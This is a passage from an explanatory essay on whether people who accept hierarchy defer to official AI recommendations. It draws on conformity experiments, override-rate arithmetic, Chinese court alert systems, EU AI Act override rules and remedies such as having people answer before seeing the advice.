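Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, used milder pressure in Russia, which has a power distance score of 93. They gave participants 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call and heard the answers of six other people, who were secretly working for the researchers. Others heard an AI give either a brief answer or an answer with one or two sentences of reasoning. On most of the dilemmas, these answers went against what Russians usually say. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity,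 participants averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers.

An order needs no reasons, so participants who took the AI's answers as orders should have followed the brief ones about as readily as those that gave reasons. These participants seem to have been responding to arguments, or perhaps to signs of intelligence. But they believed that the AI was just taking part in the same task, so it had no more right to instruct them than another participant did.

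## Overriding an AI recommendation, in experiments and at work

Most software at work gives recommendations that employees are free to override. If people who accept hierarchy treat an official recommendation as an order, they should override it less often than others do, even when they think it is wrong. Override rates are therefore a convenient but imperfect test of the hypothesis, because people also have little reason to override a system that is seldom wrong.

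### Why a low override rate can be a good sign

Suppose an AI recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 100 benefit claims and is right about 90. Two clerks, Ana and Ben, each review all 100. Ana overrides 2 of the AI's errors and 1 of its correct recommendations. Because a claim can only be paid or refused, overriding an error always gives the right decision, so she ends with 90 + 2 − 1 = 91 correct decisions. Ben overrides 6 errors and 12 correct recommendations, so he ends with 90 + 6 − 12 = 84.

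Ana overrode 3 per cent of the recommendations and caught 2 of the 10 errors. Ben overrode 18 per cent and caught 6, but he would have made 6 more correct decisions by accepting every recommendation. An inspector might still praise Ben for catching more errors and call Ana a rubber stamp.

What counts is how well a person tells errors from correct answers. If the AI is right with probability p, and the person overrides a share c of its errors and a share f of its correct answers, then

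final accuracy = p + (1 − p)c − pf

Overriding improves on the AI alone only if c / f is greater than p / (1 − p). When the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. Ana was 18 times as likely and Ben only 4.5 times. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. The table shows how many correct decisions per 100 the two clerks would make if they kept the same c and f with other AIs.

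| AI alone | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| 90 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 86.4 |

Ben reviews a poor AI better than Ana does, but with the best AI even Ana does slight harm. Needless overrides do more harm as the AI improves, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to catch. People would presumably override less as they noticed the improvement, though perhaps not quickly enough to avoid that harm.

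The count also gives every mistake equal weight. If leaving an AI error in place did more than 2.75 times as much harm as a needless override, Ben's record with the original AI would be better. This could happen if the AI's errors were mostly refusals that left people unable to pay rent, while Ben's own mistakes were mostly small overpayments.

Override records also omit the errors a person noticed but let pass, a gap that is more important for the hypothesis. Ana may have overridden only two errors because she noticed only two. A colleague with an identical record may have noticed six and let four pass because the screen showed the ministry's seal. Only the colleague gave way against her own judgement. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to find out privately what each of them thought.

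### Experiments with wrong advice

The visual search experiment by Schwanz and colleagues included both wrong AI answers and a measure of power distance. They did not report how often participants overrode the AI, but their accuracy figures give a minimum. One AI was wrong on 40 trials in 100, while participants were wrong on about 7. Even if all 7 mistakes came from following the AI, participants must have rejected at least 33 of its 40 wrong answers, or 82 per cent. For the better AI, which was wrong on 20 trials in 100, the minimum is 13, or 65 per cent.

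Accuracy did not vary with power distance, so there is no sign that people who accepted hierarchy let more errors through. But participants could see the shapes for themselves, while a clerk judging whether a stranger's income statement is honest has much less evidence. The AI also had no official standing, so the experiment tests only a general link between power distance and deferring to machines.

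Evidence from other tasks shows that people can override an AI too freely or defer to it too often. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) summarizes a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Decision-making tasks showed losses relative to the better of the two. Such a loss means that people overrode the AI too freely, like Ben, if the AI was better, or deferred to it too often if the people were better. The average combines both errors, so it cannot show how common harmful deference is.

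A clearer sign of harmful deference is a person doing worse with the AI than without it. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that found this among workers doing tasks beyond the AI's abilities. On tasks within its abilities, workers with the AI could outperform those without it. Neither Vaccaro nor Dell'Acqua studied official labels or acceptance of hierarchy, so their work doesn't show whether power distance makes the harm worse.

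### Expected accuracy and the threshold for following

Two people may respond differently to the same recommendation because they disagree about how good it is or because they require different levels of quality before they will follow it. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) call these differences in predictions and differences in trust thresholds, and try to measure them separately.

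The 103 American participants played four investment games of 24 rounds each. A human managed the fund in two of the games and an algorithm in the other two. In every round, participants forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest and then saw the actual return. The researchers matched the returns so that the algorithms did almost exactly as well as the humans. A participant's threshold was the forecast at which they were equally likely to invest or stay out.

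On average, participants invested about equally often with both kinds of manager, but 46 invested more often with the algorithms, 45 more often with the humans, and 12 showed no difference. Differences in forecasts accounted for about 18 per cent of this variation, and differences in thresholds for about 47 per cent. The two were uncorrelated (r = 0.002), so people who expected more of algorithms did not tend to have lower thresholds for them.

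The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because Fenneman and colleagues calculated the thresholds from the same investment decisions they were trying to explain. Someone who invests in an algorithm's fund despite a poor forecast will have a low threshold almost by definition. The lack of correlation is more informative, although with 103 people the true correlation could still be as large as about 0.2 in either direction. Participants were also deciding whether to invest, and never overrode a recommendation.

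The distinction is still useful, because it shows where power distance could enter. A simple model, with invented numbers, applies it to the benefits clerk. She gains 1 from a correct decision and 0 from a wrong one, and overriding costs her k, whether or not she turns out to be right. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability p of being right, following it is worth p to her and overriding it is worth 1 − p − k. She therefore follows it when

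p ≥ (1 − k) / 2

If overriding carries no penalty (k = 0), her threshold is 0.5, so she follows only recommendations that she thinks are at least as likely to be right as wrong. If k is 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.3, and she will follow some recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong, such as one she gives a 35 per cent chance of being right.

An expert label should work mainly by raising p, her estimate that the recommendation is correct. If it raised p from 0.35 to 0.55, she would follow the recommendation even with no cost to overriding it. An official label could instead raise that cost, k, without changing p. She would comply in both cases, so the records would look the same. If power distance lowers the threshold for following a recommendation, people who accept hierarchy should follow official recommendations more often than others who give the same estimate of their accuracy.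 If it affects expected accuracy, the two groups should give different estimates.

### How much control people want over AI

Culture might also affect how much people value control over an AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 348 people to imagine a future AI, such as one that managed a home, monitored wildlife or found errors on an assembly line. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI did and how important it was to feel a connection with it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

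| | Chinese | African Americans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| Importance of connection | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| Preferred an AI with autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Preferred an AI that interacts on its own terms | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| Preferred an AI that also needs care from people | 59% | 31% | 17% |

The Chinese participants cared less about control than either American group, as one might expect from the hypothesis. But they scored only about half a standard deviation below the European Americans, and the Chinese average was well above the middle of the scale. Cultural group accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in the importance of control, compared with 17 per cent for connection.

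Ge and colleagues, who did not measure power distance, attribute the results to a different cultural contrast. They argue that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in charge of them, while Chinese people more often see the two as connected and expect influence to run both ways. On this account, wanting to control AI is the more hierarchical attitude, because it places the human above the AI. The last row of the table fits this explanation better than it fits deference, since people seem unlikely to regard an AI that needs looking after as a superior.

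These were also preferences about imaginary products, and Ge and colleagues do not know whether they predict how people treat real ones. Someone who wants control over "what an AI does" may be thinking of setting its goals, and may happily accept its individual decisions. The ratings therefore can't be used to estimate override rates.

### Three costs of overriding at work

In most experiments, a participant who overrides an AI risks only a wrong answer and perhaps the loss of a small bonus. An employee who does so may also doubt her own judgement, face her superior's disapproval, or have to justify the decision in writing.

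| Cost | When the employee bears it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Whenever she disagrees, even in private | Reliable feedback on her own accuracy and the system's |
| A superior's disapproval | When a superior learns of the override, or might | Keeping individual overrides from superiors |
| Written justification | On every override, even one that everyone approves of | Dropping the form, or requiring reasons for acceptance too |

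Self-doubt mostly affects expected accuracy. An employee who distrusts her own reading of a case will think the software is more likely to be right, which may be sensible. Disapproval and paperwork instead raise the threshold for overriding, without giving her any reason to think the recommendation is right.

Power distance has an obvious connection with disapproval, since the index partly measures how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. It could also make paperwork a stronger deterrent, even if the form takes the same ten minutes everywhere. An employee who thinks subordinates should not question decisions may see the form as a written challenge to whoever chose the software, while a more egalitarian employee may find it merely tedious. Power distance could conceivably increase self-doubt too, if people take the institution's rank as a sign that its software must be good,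 but this further assumes that rank implies expertise.

If people follow the system mainly to avoid disapproval and paperwork, they are deferring to the institution behind it. In an office where the boss distrusts the software and wants staff to check it, employees who accept hierarchy should then override it more than their colleagues do, while employees who see the machine itself as the authority should keep following it. Airlines' changing instructions on when pilots should use automation would have been a good opportunity to test this.

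A simpler test would keep the software and its seal the same and vary only whether a superior can see each override. If the link between power distance belief and compliance disappeared when the superior couldn't see, concern about the superior's disapproval would be the likely explanation.

An employer can make an AI's recommendations harder to override without changing the software. Yasseri and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one version, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. The AI has more influence in the second version, although it is no more accurate.

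### What Chinese courts require

China's courts are a real example of such an arrangement in a country with high power distance. The rules mostly concern consistency with earlier judgments, and courts increasingly use software to find those judgments and detect departures from them. The Diplomat (2019) describes a rule that the court's president and the judge's division director should begin supervision when a judgment conflicts with a similar one from the same court or a higher court. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) reports that guidance has required courts to search for similar cases when handling certain kinds of case since July 2020.

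Software can compare a judge's draft with those earlier judgments. According to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, an inconsistency warning would require the judge to explain the difference. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, draws on fieldwork and documents to describe a stricter practice, in which judges must justify a departure to the court's leadership before proceeding. Some platforms also propose corrections. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

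Judges are formally free to ignore AI recommendations. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) state that AI must never replace a judge's decision, that its results are for reference only, and that users may decline its help or stop using it at any time. But the same document tells courts to support software that warns of deviating judgments. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

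Judges may feel pressure to comply because a judge who departs from the similar cases must answer alone for any mistake. The right to decline the software's help gives judges little freedom if their leaders still receive the alert.

The alerts make the software influential, but much of the authority belongs to people. Luo reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a similar case. Even a judge who doesn't think the algorithm is competent may give way to an alert out of deference to those authorities, to the earlier judges or to the leader who will read the explanation.

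Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, offers some evidence on how judges respond to rank. He examined official reports on two court platforms, but did not study how judges used them. The platform in Jiangxi province notifies a judge when a higher court reverses a ruling, and asks whether the judge agrees or objects. The Jiangxi court's own report admitted that lower-court judges were reluctant to object and that higher-court judges disliked objections. These judges were reluctant to contradict human superiors, but objecting to an official AI could easily provoke the same displeasure. Lower courts also have reason to be cautious because reversals count against them in performance evaluations.

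Papagianneas also cites research suggesting that rules can reduce this kind of deference. Reforms that began in 2014 gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases and required courts to record interventions by their leaders. Judges then became more resistant to these interventions. The change in incentives explains this better than a change in culture, since China presumably did not become much less hierarchical in so short a time.

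None of these accounts includes figures on how often judges override a wrong alert. The nearest figures are from Shanghai, where *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that judges accepted 75.8 per cent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations prepared with AI and 65.6 per cent of those prepared without it. The AI-assisted recommendations may have been better, or prosecutors may have used AI for easier cases. Judges were also responding to a prosecutor's recommendation, so the gap does not show deference to the AI.

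The prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the AI's number after seeing it. This is an anchoring effect, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their estimate towards it. Anchoring can occur without a superior or official approval, so it could produce compliance in Shanghai that has nothing to do with power distance.

Comparing Chinese judges with judges elsewhere could also confuse the effect of power distance on judges with the effect of the rules they work under. Hierarchical institutions may be more likely to adopt rules that discourage overriding. If they are, compliance will be higher in countries with high power distance even if judges everywhere respond to a given rule in the same way. Comparing judges who work under the same rule would avoid this problem.

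### The right to override in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include many that help courts apply the law or help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits.

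These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers whether a person can override an AI recommendation and, to some extent, misplaced trust in the machine. It does not stop employers from requiring a written explanation for every override or disapproving of staff who make many. A benefits office could therefore give a clerk a working override button and still give her good reasons not to use it. If power distance acts through disapproval, people who accept hierarchy would be less likely to use the button.

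### Remedies

Having people answer before they see the advice is a well-known remedy for anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, along with designs that made participants wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made participants rely less on wrong suggestions than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which may discourage employers from adopting them.

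Experiments that measure the weight of advice require participants to give their own answer before they see the recommendation. Because answering first can reduce deference, these experiments may understate deference in workplaces where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

A court in Shenzhen uses a similar order. Liu and Li (2025) report in *How do judges use large language models?* that judges there make an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judges then revise the text. Deciding first should keep the model from anchoring the verdict. But a judge who has to write her own reasons sometimes discovers that they do not hold up, and she may miss this when the reasons come from a model that can argue fluently for either side. Liu and Li describe the arrangement but do not compare it with another.

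Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation also does little to prevent disapproval. In the Chinese alert systems, the warning appears after the judge has drafted a judgment, and she then has to explain it to her superiors.

Explicit permission to disagree addresses that problem more directly, but the evidence that it works is weak. Cormier and colleagues gave every participant in their robot experiment permission to leave, so the experiment cannot show whether the permission made a difference. The Jiangxi platform invited judges to object, but many remained reluctant, perhaps because the invitation came from the software and not from the senior colleagues whose displeasure they risked.

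A proper test would vary who gives employees permission to disagree with the AI. Some would read it on the screen, some would hear it from their own superior, and others would be told nothing. If people who accept hierarchy hold back out of respect for their superiors, the superior's permission should increase their overrides of wrong advice much more than the on-screen message does.

Early experience may also matter. Participants in the investment games who encountered an algorithm first invested 6.9 percentage points more often with algorithms than with humans, while those who encountered a human first invested 3.3 percentage points less often with algorithms. Fenneman and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the threshold. Training that lets new staff decide cases themselves before they use the software might therefore make them readier to override it, but it could also make them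 reject good advice. If a remedy made Ana decide like Ben, she would catch three times as many errors but make seven fewer correct decisions in every hundred.
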